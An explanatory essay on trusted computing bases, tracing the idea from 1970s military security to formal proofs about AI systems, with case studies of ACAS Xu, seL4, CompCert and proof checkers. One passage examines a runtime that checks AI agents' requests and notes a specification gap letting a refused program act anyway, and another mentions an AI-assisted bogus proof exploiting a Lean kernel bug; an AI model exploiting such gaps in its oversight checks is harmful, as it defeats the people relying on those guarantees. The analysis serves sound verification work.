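# What a formal guarantee about an AI system must trust, and how to make that trusted base small

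## What is a trusted computing base, and where does the idea come from?

A trusted computing base, or trusted base for short, is everything whose failure could make a guarantee about a system false without anyone noticing. The term comes from computer security in the 1970s, where it meant the hardware and software that kept the users of a shared computer out of one another's files. People who prove theorems about programs later adopted it, and it now also applies to attempts to prove that an AI system will stay within stated limits. Such a proof relies on much more than its own logic, including a mathematical description of the world around the system and the chip the system runs on. An error in any of these can make the guarantee false even if the proof's logic is correct.

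A specification states what a system must or must not do, in notation exact enough for a machine to process. A proof is a series of steps from axioms to a claim, where each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof about a program can cover every possible input, not only those somebody tested. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Csmith, a program that generates test cases, exposed 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in its rival LLVM, but none in the parts of CompCert that its developers had verified. Anyone who relies on all of CompCert must trust the unverified parts without a proof, so those parts belong to the trusted base.

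A solver is a program that searches for an answer, such as whether a set of constraints has a solution. A checker is a program that takes a finished proof, or other evidence, and accepts or rejects it without doing any searching. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker can still reject true claims. One that rejected everything would be useless, but it wouldn't lead anyone to believe something false.

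### "Trusted" means relied upon

A component of a trusted computing base is "trusted" in the sense that the guarantee depends on it, even if it is badly written. Calling it trustworthy would require good reasons to think it works. Because the guarantee depends on every trusted component, a long list of them is a weakness, and engineers try to shorten it.

Official usage has blurred this distinction. Speakers in the Department of Defense's *Proceedings of the Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative Program* (1979) used "trusted" as praise for computers with enough hardware and software safeguards to process several levels of classified information at once. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) came closer to the distinction by using the word for a system that people believe to be secure, whether or not it is.

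### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but no operating system on the market could reliably isolate them from one another. It commissioned a panel of experts, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents their conclusions. The panel concentrated on the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the machine. Attack exercises by "tiger teams" had succeeded in every case the panel knew of. But Anderson pointed out that a failed attack would not have shown that a system was free of flaws, so the Air Force needed a design that allowed a complete argument for its security.

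The panel's proposal was the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do, and blocks whatever the list does not allow. Any real mechanism that implements the idea has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

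The second volume of Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* equates "small enough" with being capable of proof.

Anderson showed that a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, a system of his time, failed all three requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. But for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that protection switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. It was not tamper-proof either, since attackers had already broken in several times.

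Three years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made the demand for smallness a general design principle, economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." The paper also lists complete mediation, the rule that the system must check every access to every object.

Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who managed the panel's study, gave the most demanding version of the idea. He defined a security kernel as a small core of hardware and operating-system code that still protects the data even if an antagonist has built everything else. The slides he showed at the Department of Defense seminar date this definition to 1972. Any proposed trusted base can be tested the same way, by asking whether the guarantee would still hold if an enemy controlled everything outside it.

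### A file server with one path to the disk, and with two

A file server's specification might allow a program to obtain the contents of a file only if the user it runs for has permission to read that file. All requests go to a single access-control routine, which looks up the user and the file in a permission table and calls the disk driver only if the table allows it. To save time at night, an administrator then installs a backup program that reads the disk directly.

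| Component | One path to the disk | Backup program added |
|---|---|---|
| Access-control routine | inside | inside |
| Permission table and the code that edits it | inside | inside |
| Login code that ties a request to a user | inside | inside |
| Disk driver | inside | inside |
| Hardware and operating-system code that block other routes to the disk | inside | inside |
| Compiler that translated all this code | inside | inside |
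| Users' editors, viewers and search tools | outside | outside |
| Backup program, its settings and its scheduler | absent | inside |
| Storage that holds the copies | absent | inside |

The disk driver is part of the trusted computing base because a faulty driver could return a block from the wrong file. An editor is not, because even a buggy or hostile one can obtain only what its user is allowed to read.

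The access-control routine is unchanged, so any proof about it remains valid. But the routine's correctness no longer implies that the server keeps its files private, because that inference held only while the routine was the sole way in. Under Anderson's rule, programs that bypass the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards of tamper resistance and smallness. If the routine has 400 lines and the backup program has 20,000, letting the backup program bypass the check makes the code that needs scrutiny about fifty times larger. Hardware can also provide a second path. Nibaldi (1979) noted in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a specification for the research organisation MITRE, that an input/output device able to reach any area of memory can behave like an active user of the system.

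One fix is for the access-control routine to encrypt each file before passing it to the backup program. The trusted computing base then includes the encryption code and its key, but no longer includes the backup program and its storage. They can be left out only for this specification. If the server must also guarantee that no file is ever lost, the backup program has to work, so it must be added back to the trusted computing base.

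Changing the specification can also add components to the trusted base that nobody has modified. *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979) gives an example in which Smith has no access to a file, but his confederate Jones does and makes him a copy. The file server's specification permits this. If a stricter specification required that the contents never reach Smith by any route, Jones's editor would be part of the trusted base unless the server also controlled where Jones's programs could write.

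### Who named it, and what the Orange Book made of it

The term "trusted computing base" was in use by October 1979, although some later accounts credit it to a 1981 paper by the British computer scientist John Rushby. Nibaldi's evaluation criteria, dated 25 October 1979, use it for the result of identifying all protection-related functions, separating them from the rest of the system and isolating them against tampering. Nibaldi's specification of 30 November has the term as its title, and covers a security kernel and the "trusted processes" that work alongside it. It is unclear whether anyone used the phrase earlier.

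Rushby introduced the separation kernel to address a difficulty with those trusted processes. The standard military model let a program read only files at or below its own security level, and modify only files at or above it. A print service must run at the highest level to read everyone's documents, but the rules then forbid it to delete a low-level document after printing it. Designers therefore exempted such services from the rules, and every exemption enlarged the trusted base. Lipner (2015), a member of the 1972 panel, writes in his history *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that systems without exceptions were unusable, but that the exceptions undermined the soundness of the model.

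Rushby proposed that the kernel should only make one computer behave like several separate ones, joined by a few known communication lines. It should enforce no policy about secrets. The only property to prove about the kernel is then that nothing passes between these compartments except along those lines. A print service or a file server runs in its own compartment, and its designers prove whatever that service requires.

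The US government meanwhile made the trusted base part of its procurement criteria. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, called the Orange Book after the color of its cover, appeared in August 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued it as a standard. It graded commercial systems from class D, minimal protection, up to A1, which required a formally verified design. Drafts had included a higher class, A2, with proof down to the source code, but according to Lipner the final text reduced this to a speculative section.

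By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed evaluation at or above class B2, the middle of the Orange Book scale. Lipner attributes this mainly to a lack of buyers. Most of the effort went into class C2, which ordinary commercial systems could reach with some added features. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products, and the evaluated products held up no better than the rest. Most of the evaluated products had large trusted bases, so their record is stronger evidence against certifying a large base than against building a small one. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the decade.

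### From security to proof

The 1972 panel had already recognized that a correct source program is little help if the compiler inserts a trap door into the machine code. Anderson therefore asked for compilers that were either certified free of trap doors or produced output that others could check independently. Checking the output replaces the compiler with a checker in the trusted base, which is worthwhile if the checker is much simpler than the compiler.

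For many problems, checking an answer takes less work than finding it. Splitting 8,051 into two factors by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, the last of them by 83, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. That multiplication gives the same assurance whether the factors came from a careful mathematician, a buggy program or a lucky guess. The person checking must still state the requirements correctly. If they don't say that both factors must be greater than 1, then 1 × 8,051 passes.

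The same asymmetry is even greater for proofs. At each point in a search, many rules may apply to many statements, so the number of possible proofs grows explosively with their length. A checker only compares each step of one finished proof with a short list of rules. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) add in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that, by results of Gödel and Turing, no search program of fixed size is general enough for every purpose. Developers keep adding features to such programs, which become "large and ugly" and hard to trust, while a checker can stay small. The search program can then remain outside the trusted base, like Schell's antagonist, because the checker rejects any bad proof it produces. Many proof assistants, the programs in which people write and check formal proofs, work this way. The requirement that their proofs suit a small independent checker is called the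 de Bruijn criterion.

Appel and colleagues brought the two traditions together by applying the plan to a security problem. In proof-carrying code, a stranger sends a machine-language program with a proof that it will never execute an illegal instruction or access memory outside a given range. The recipient trusts neither the stranger nor the compiler, and runs the program only if the proof passes a check. The trusted base of their system was under 2,700 lines. Java virtual machines, which are also meant to run strangers' code safely, had trusted bases of between 50,000 and 200,000 lines. Early Java-enabled browsers had averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the largest virtual machine would contain about 67 such bugs, and the small base about one. The comparison explains why the team counted lines, although the browser bug rate may not apply to proof checkers,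 and one bug in a checker may be enough to make it accept a false theorem.

Most of what remained was the specification rather than the checker. The specification took up 1,865 lines, and 1,465 of those described the instructions of the Sparc processor on which the programs were to run. Appel and colleagues allow an adversary to supply the proof, but the axioms and the statement of the theorem must come from a trusted source. A single bad axiom that counts as a proof of any formula makes every falsehood provable, and an adversary who could choose the theorem could substitute an irrelevant claim and prove that. Every definition the statement uses must also come from a trusted source. If the line that describes the processor's "load" instruction is wrong, the checker will correctly accept a proof about a processor that behaves differently from the real one.

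## What does a guarantee about an AI system still have to trust?

A formal guarantee about an AI system is conditional. Its claim holds if the world model, the specification, the checker, the compiler, the hardware and the human review are all correct. The world model is the formal description of the surroundings in which the system acts.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The Guaranteed Safe AI framework, a later proposal for AI systems with provable limits, has a similar structure. The verifier reports whether the modeled system has the property in the modeled environment, but not whether the models match reality, which is often hard to establish. Seshia and colleagues write that it may be impossible even to define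 all the variables that matter for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Two aircraft in open sky are easier to describe, and a collision-avoidance system has become a standard test case for verifiers of neural networks.

### A neural network that advises an aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table of advice for every situation, then used neural networks to compress the table by a factor of 1,000. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined a prototype with 45 small networks. Once a second, the software picks one based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That network uses the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft to recommend a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

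In Bak and Tran's world model, the other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at constant speed, the sensors have no noise, and the protected aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately. If a real intruder turned, the aircraft could collide even though a safety theorem remained true of the model. A delayed response could also lead to a collision, since at the model's top speed of 1,200 feet per second, an aircraft that turns five seconds late has flown 6,000 feet past the point where it turns in the model. The analysis defines a collision as an approach within 500 feet at the same altitude, and it checks for one only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second cross that 1,000-foot zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

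If the specification is wrong, every listed property can hold and the aircraft can still be unsafe. One much-studied property requires a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for properties of this kind and tried it on the prototype networks. But a network could satisfy this property by alternating between strong left and strong right turns every second, so that the aircraft flies almost straight on. Proving that the aircraft never collide requires following both of them over time. Bak and Tran worked backward from every possible collision. They computed where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that led there, and repeated the step. In some of the paths they found, the aircraft started more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range,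 and collided even under the ideal assumptions.

The checker can also be wrong. The theory behind *Reluplex* uses real numbers, but the solver uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, which introduces rounding errors. If rounding hides the only input on which the network gives bad advice, the solver reports that no such input exists, and the report looks like a correct one. Proof assistants have had similar faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the proof assistant Lean displaying its usual signs of success beside a bogus proof a few lines long.

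A compiler error might change the advice on a few inputs without crashing the program. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, and many processors can compute a × b + c in a single instruction. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reports that CompCert once printed some of these instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. For example, if a, b and c are 2, 3 and 4, swapping b and c gives 11 instead of 10. The bug survived because it affected only programs that requested the instruction explicitly, which few do.

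Hardware can fail even when everything else is correct. Suppose a weight of 0.5 is stored in memory as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, and a cosmic ray flips the highest bit of its exponent. The weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ and dominates all the others, so the network may give the same advice wherever the intruder is.

Human review covers the judgments that no program makes, such as whether it is fair to model the intruder as flying straight and whether the formal property matches what the aviation authority wants. Suppose someone reverses two bounds, so the property requires a turn whenever the intruder is both more than 50,000 feet away and less than 5,000 feet away. No input meets that condition, so every network passes, including one that never recommends a turn. The verifier's report would not show the mistake, so the reviewer has to catch it.

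The guarantee also assumes that the network that runs matches the one that was verified. The onboard computer rounds differently from the verifier. Ordinary code picks one of the 45 networks each second, and if it picks the wrong one, the advice can be wrong even though every network passed its own checks. Bak and Tran proved their system safe for a restricted range of speeds, but only in a version that rounds inputs to a grid before passing them to the network. The theorem does not cover a system that omits this rounding step.

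### Three published inventories

seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. Its developers list what the proof relies on in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | What the developers take on trust |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| Hardware | It behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
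| Hardware management | The code that manages caches and address translation is correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct initial state |
| Virtual memory | The developers found all the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs |
| Direct memory access | No other device overwrites the kernel's memory |
| Side channels | The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak |
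| Logic | The axioms of higher-order logic are consistent |
| Proof assistant | It checked this particular proof correctly |

The developers know that the side-channel assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. This affects only the proof that secrets do not leak. The list omits the compiler because, on some processors, a separate tool verifies its output. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to look at the assumptions listed before the last two, because the earlier ones are much more likely to cause trouble.

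Part of this list is guaranteed to be complete. As a reply in the forum thread *Which code is verified?* explains, every function that the kernel's entry points call must have either a proof or an explicit assumption, or the top-level proof fails. No similar check forces the developers to list every relevant fact about the hardware. They acknowledge this for virtual memory, where readers have to trust that the developers found all the conditions.

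CompCert's theorem says that if compilation succeeds and the C program never does anything the language leaves undefined, then the assembly code behaves as the source does. Monniaux and Boulmé traced what this relies on from one end of the compiler to the other:

- the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), the part that alone decides whether to accept a proof step;
- the tool that translates CompCert from Rocq into the programming language OCaml, and OCaml's own compiler;
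- the formal definition of C, and the mostly unverified code that turns a text file into it;
- the code that expands and prints the final assembly instructions;
- the assembler and linker, the formal description of the processor, and the conventions by which compiled code calls other libraries.

Engineers have used this inventory to decide what to leave out of a product. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) cites the study for the limits of CompCert's proof, and the platform does not use the compiler's unproved extensions. Proposals for "trust manifests" would attach such a list to every verified result.

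*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) lists what must be trusted in Mashin, a system that governs AI agents while they run. An agent's program can act only by issuing requests, such as to call a language model or fetch a web page. A runtime checks each request before carrying it out and records it afterward. McCann proved in Rocq that every program in the formal model acts only after such checks. The guarantee relies on Rocq's kernel, two libraries, a runtime that matches the formal model, and the absence of hidden effects such as side channels, hardware faults or a compromised machine.

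McCann tested the match between runtime and model on more than 70,000 random inputs. On the 188th, the specification allowed a command that the runtime refused because a permission was missing from the runtime's table. That error only blocked a legitimate action, but a mismatch in the other direction would let a forbidden one through. The paper is inconsistent about what the tests covered. Most passages describe comparisons with the deployed runtime, but the limitations section says the tests used a reference interpreter instead. It is therefore safer to keep treating the match as an assumption.

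McCann's list omits the specification. This matters because the main theorem's definition of a safe program permits an action after any check, whatever the result. A program that received a refusal and acted anyway would satisfy the definition, so the main theorem alone guarantees less than its name suggests. The modeled runtime instead loops forever after a refusal, and McCann proves separately that a denied request causes no action.

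### Where the bugs were

All the CompCert bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé describe were in the unverified parts or in the specification. Two were in the front end, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé blame tedious code, many special cases and a lack of systematic tests. They found no bugs from the translation into OCaml or from the axioms that connect the proof to outside code, although academics give these much attention.

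Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the same pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a test program duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and injected system errors. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols.

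Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the "shim layer", the thin layer that connects verified code to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate packets, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite newer data.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to execute each request only once. When the team changed seven lines to switch off the code that filters out duplicate requests, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not regard it as a bug. In Chapar, a test client should have checked that a photo was present, but it instead rechecked a condition the program had already established, so the check could never fail.

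The other three were in verification tools. IronFleet's build program read the line of output that gave the number of errors, but not the later line reporting that the prover had crashed. As a result, it reported any program as verified, even one that asserted a plain falsehood. The prover crashed because the distribution mistakenly combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications and left the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers out of scope, so their numbers are not evidence that connecting code is worse than those parts. Their finding of no protocol bugs is stronger evidence, because they searched for them specifically. In four comparable unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year.

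A test in April 2026 had a similar result for code that AI wrote and proved. Ten AI agents had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in the Lean language, and Lean (2026) presented the result as proved correct. One main theorem is that compressing any data below a size limit and then decompressing it gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan describes using an AI agent to try to break the library. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in huge numbers of malformed inputs, for about 19 hours and found two bugs in 105,823,818 executions.

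One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which requested as much memory as the archive's header specified without checking that number against the file's size. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. Nobody had stated or proved a theorem about this code, and the theorem about compression and decompression does not cover hostile archives.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but a 64-bit computer does this addition modulo 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result is 23, so the program reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far past the end of them. Attackers often exploit overflows of this kind. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

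The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own code. The proofs are only part of the reason, since Lean's type system rules out many such errors even in code with no theorems proved about it.

### Adding up the risks

A simple inequality, the union bound, shows how the parts of the inventory combine. If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are the events that each part contains an undetected error, then

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

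The right-hand side can be larger because it counts a case twice when two parts fail together. The following table uses invented numbers for illustration.

| Part | Chance of an undetected error | With a better checker |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Specification | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Human review | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Link to the running network | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Compiler | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
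| Hardware | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Checker | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Upper bound on total risk | 0.036111 | 0.036110001 |

Reducing the checker's error rate from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the bound by about 0.000001, or about 0.003 percent of its value. Halving the specification's risk from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the bound by 0.005, about 5,000 times as much.

The bound covers only the listed parts, so it leaves out the risk from any hidden effects missing from the table. The bound is also too pessimistic because it treats every error as fatal. Fonseca and colleagues point out that verified code violates a proved property only if the programmers made a mistake and an error in the specification or the verifier hides that mistake.

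The inequality holds even when errors are correlated, but correlation can make the numbers that go into it wrong. Suppose the one-in-a-hundred chance that the specification is wrong came from multiplying a one-in-ten chance that the author errs by a one-in-ten chance that the reviewer misses the error. If the reviewer shares the author's misunderstanding, the true figure is closer to one in ten. The numbers must also cover the same period, because a specification error is present from the first flight, while the risk of a memory fault grows with every hour in the air.

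A figure of one in a million for the checker also holds only if nobody is looking for its bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it very unlikely that honest developers would stumble on a flaw in Rocq's kernel and prove something false without noticing, although they cite an average of one critical bug in Rocq a year. Someone who searches for such flaws is much more likely to succeed. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, published in July 2026. Its author had produced it with the help of AI, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

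## What makes a proof checkable by a small independent program?

A small program can check a proof if the proof is stored in full and every step follows by one of a few fixed rules, so that the program never has to search. Henk Barendregt named this requirement the de Bruijn criterion in 1997, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Barendregt, whom pqnelson quotes in *On Kernel Size*, asks for public proofs that a "reasonably simple proof-checker" can verify, and for a checker that a person can verify "by hand".

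A proof may fill several megabytes, as Barendregt and Wiedijk point out in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, but the checker can be short enough for a mathematician to inspect. Anyone who still doubts the result can run a different checker on the same proof.

Some authors use the term "de Bruijn criterion" more loosely. Wiedijk, in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, applies it to any proof assistant in which only a small kernel has to be correct. That includes systems built on the LCF architecture, which discard each proof as they go, so an outsider has nothing to recheck. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, treats the criterion and the architecture as alternatives.

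### AUTOMATH

Around 1966 de Bruijn began work on AUTOMATH, a language for writing mathematics that a computer could check. It is based on types, which de Bruijn explains in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* through the English phrase "is a". AUTOMATH handles "3 is a natural number" and "this expression is a proof of that statement" in the same way.

Suppose a book already contains a proof that for any real number x, if p(x) > 3 then q(x) < 5. To conclude that q(a + b) < 5, the user supplies the expression a + b and a reference to an earlier proof that p(a + b) > 3. The checker confirms that a + b is a real number. It then replaces x with a + b in the theorem's assumption and confirms that the reference leads to a proof of the resulting statement. Both are type checks, and the checker does not need to distinguish expressions that stand for numbers from those that stand for proofs.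 Using one mechanism for both helps keep the checker small.

In the early 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, into AUTOMATH, and a computer checked all of it. The length of the translation and the checking time grew only in proportion to the length of the original. De Bruijn considered this essential, since exponential growth would have limited the method to toy examples. Memory was a problem, though speed never was.

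De Bruijn also distinguished a proof from a computer's answer. If a search program reports that a puzzle has 24,103 solutions, then even if the program and compiler are verified, this proves at most a conditional statement about what an ideal machine would output. His remedy was to refine the program so that it writes out a proof as it works, which a checker can then examine. Anyone can inspect any part of that proof, though perhaps nobody will ever read it. He disliked "black box systems" that fill a gap in an argument and then throw the proof away.

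### A proof object, checked step by step

What a user types into a modern proof assistant is usually a script, a list of instructions for finding a proof. Only that assistant can run it, and perhaps only that version. The proof object is the finished construction that the script produces. The proof object for "A implies A" fits on two lines in LF, a notation for defining logics that Appel and colleagues used for their small checker. It relies on four trusted declarations:

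```
form  : type
pf    : form -> type
imp   : form -> form -> form
imp_i : {X : form} {Y : form} (pf X -> pf Y) -> pf (X imp Y)
```

The first declares a type of formulas. The second gives every formula a type of its own, whose members are the proofs of that formula. The third builds the formula "X implies Y" out of X and Y. The last is a rule of logic: given two formulas and a function that turns any proof of X into a proof of Y, it returns a proof of "X implies Y". Curly brackets mean "for every", and square brackets introduce the argument of a function. The theorem and its proof are then:

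```
imp_refl : {A : form} pf (A imp A)
         = [A : form] imp_i A A ([p : pf A] p)
```

The part before the equals sign is the claim, and the part after it is the proof object. The innermost piece, `[p : pf A] p`, is a function that takes a proof of A and hands it back unchanged. The checker works out the type of the proof object and compares it with the claim:

1. It reads `[A : form]`, confirms that `form` is a type, and records that A is a formula.
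2. It looks up `imp_i`, which needs two formulas. The proof object supplies A twice. After substituting A for X and for Y, the checker knows that the rule now needs a function from `pf A` to `pf A` and will return a member of `pf (A imp A)`.
3. It reads `[p : pf A]`, confirms that `pf A` is a type, and records that p belongs to it. The body of the function is just p, so the function goes from `pf A` to `pf A`, as the rule requires.
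4. It concludes that the whole object has type `{A : form} pf (A imp A)`. This matches the claim, so it accepts the proof.

Suppose someone tries to cheat by submitting `imp_i A B ([p : pf A] p)` as a proof of "A implies B". The rule requires a function from `pf A` to `pf B`, but the one supplied returns a member of `pf A`. The checker compares A with B, finds that they differ, and rejects the proof.

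The algorithm has five rules, and the part of the checker that computes and compares types is 167 lines of C. It is that short only because the proof object spells everything out, leaving the checker nothing to infer. People prefer to write `imp_i ([p : pf A] p)` and let the computer infer the two missing formulas. Twelf, the proof assistant in which Appel and colleagues wrote their proofs, can do that, but the code for it is about 5,000 lines long. The team kept that code out of the trusted base by having Twelf fill in the details before passing the proof to the checker.

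Calculation is also a reason to make a checker larger. Deriving 456 + 25 = 481 from axioms about zero and successor would take hundreds of steps, and a proof about machine code contains many such sums with much larger numbers. Appel and colleagues added 55 lines to the checker so that it could do 32-bit arithmetic, and estimated that this avoided millions of lines of axioms. The general policy, which Barendregt and Wiedijk call the Poincaré Principle, is that certain equations need no proof if an algorithm can confirm them. They concede that this is in some tension with the de Bruijn criterion, since every built-in calculation makes the checker larger, but defend it because the basic steps of computation are simple.

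### Is it a theorem, and what theorem is it?

Suppose someone claims that a set of computer files contains a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, divides the problem of believing this claim into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a valid derivation in a stated formal system, which a machine can settle. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formula at the end means what mathematicians mean by Fermat's Last Theorem. No machine can settle this second question, because what mathematicians mean is an informal idea.

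For the first question, Pollack recommends reading the checker instead of the proof. This saves work only if the checker is shorter than the proof. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, co-author of the prover NQTHM, that for years the program was longer than all its proofs together, so anyone who wanted to believe its results would have done better to read the proofs.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people can only accept a machine-checked proof on blind faith or reject it, because it never goes through the discussion that gradually builds confidence in ordinary mathematics. Pollack agrees that confidence comes from such a process but thinks formal proofs can go through it too. Different people can write checkers, criticize each other's, and run them on the same proof files with different compilers and processors.

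To answer the second question, a reader has to understand only the final statement, every definition it uses directly or indirectly, and any assumptions that remain unproved. The reader can skip the thousands of lemmas in between, because the checker would have rejected the proof if one of them contained an error. The files are too long to search by eye for unproved assumptions, so the reader needs a program to list them, and that program becomes part of the trusted base.

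Pollack wanted to show that believing a formal proof raises no philosophical problems beyond those of believing a proof in a journal, but admitted falling short, because the machine's result depends on how a physical device behaves, and therefore on empirical science. Formally verifying the hardware and operating system would require another enormous proof, and believing that proof would require a trusted checker. De Bruijn also saw no way to get an absolute guarantee, although he considered computers better than people at mechanical checking in every respect.

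Separating the two questions is useful in practice. Miller, in *Communicating and trusting proofs*, imagines a market in which a company publishes a theorem about its next product and pays whoever sends in a proof that its own checker accepts. The company need not know anything about the sellers or their software, but it must make sure that it has published the right theorem. Miller also proposes that every prover write its proofs in one flexible format, so that each could check the others' proofs with its own checker, but this is difficult because proof assistants use different logics.

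### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code was a demanding test of the criterion, because the sender of the program and its proof may be an attacker. George Necula, who developed the idea in the 1990s, divided the recipient's work between two programs. A verification-condition generator reads the machine code and writes a formula that should be true only if the code obeys the safety policy. A proof checker then checks that the sender's proof establishes that formula.

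The generator belongs to the trusted base. Suppose the policy allows a program to read addresses 1,000 to 1,999, and one instruction reads the address four above the number in register 2. The program ensures only that this number is between 1,000 and 1,999. A correct generator requires a proof that the number plus four is also in that range. No such proof exists, since 1,999 + 4 is 2,003, so the recipient rejects the program. A generator that omitted the "plus four" would require a proof that the number itself is in range, which is trivial. The checker would correctly accept that proof, and the program could read addresses the policy forbids.

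*Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) counts the lines that a user of Necula's checker had to trust and compares the total with that of the system Appel and colleagues built to reduce it.

| Trusted component | Necula | Appel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verification-condition generator | 23,000 | none |
| Proof checker | 1,400 | 803 |
| Interpreter for a logic-programming language | 800 | none |
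| Rules of the type system | 700 | none |
| Axioms and definitions of logic and arithmetic | no separate count | 295 |
| Description of the Sparc processor | no separate count | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | no separate count | 105 |
| Total | about 26,000 | 2,668 |

The type system in the table is a set of rules for using the kinds of data that code handles to deduce that the code is safe. Necula's checker took these rules as axioms, which was risky. Wu and colleagues cite a demonstration that one of the rules in SpecialJ, a Java system built on Necula's approach, was unsound.

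Appel and colleagues removed both the generator and the unproved rules by stating the safety theorem directly about the machine code. Their specification describes each instruction as a relation between the processor's state before and after it. For example, an instruction that adds registers 2 and 3 into register 1 sets register 1 to the sum and changes nothing else. An illegal instruction, or a read from a forbidden address, has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The theorem to prove is then a statement about the list of numbers that makes up the program, such as `safe (8420 ; 2837 ; 2938 ; 2384 ; nil)`.

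Without an intermediate formula, there is no generator to trust. The typing rules are still useful for constructing proofs, but someone must now prove them as lemmas from the description of the processor. If the axioms are consistent, no one can prove an unsound rule.

The drawback was that a proof could be 1,000 times as large as the program, because it had to justify every instruction from the definitions upward. Proofs in one of Necula's formats were only about four times as large as the program. For a 100-kilobyte program, that means sending a proof of about 400 kilobytes instead of up to 100 megabytes. Wu and colleagues considered their prototype impractical.

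### Small witnesses

Necula had found an even more compact format. If the checker contains the typing rules, it can in principle find the proof unaided, and the stranger need only send a single bit meaning that a proof exists. To prevent a long search, the stranger sends hints, a string of bits indicating which rule to try wherever several could apply. A false hint does no harm, because the checker then cannot complete the proof and rejects the program. The hints were about an eighth the size of the machine code, not counting the Java class files that the recipient also needed.

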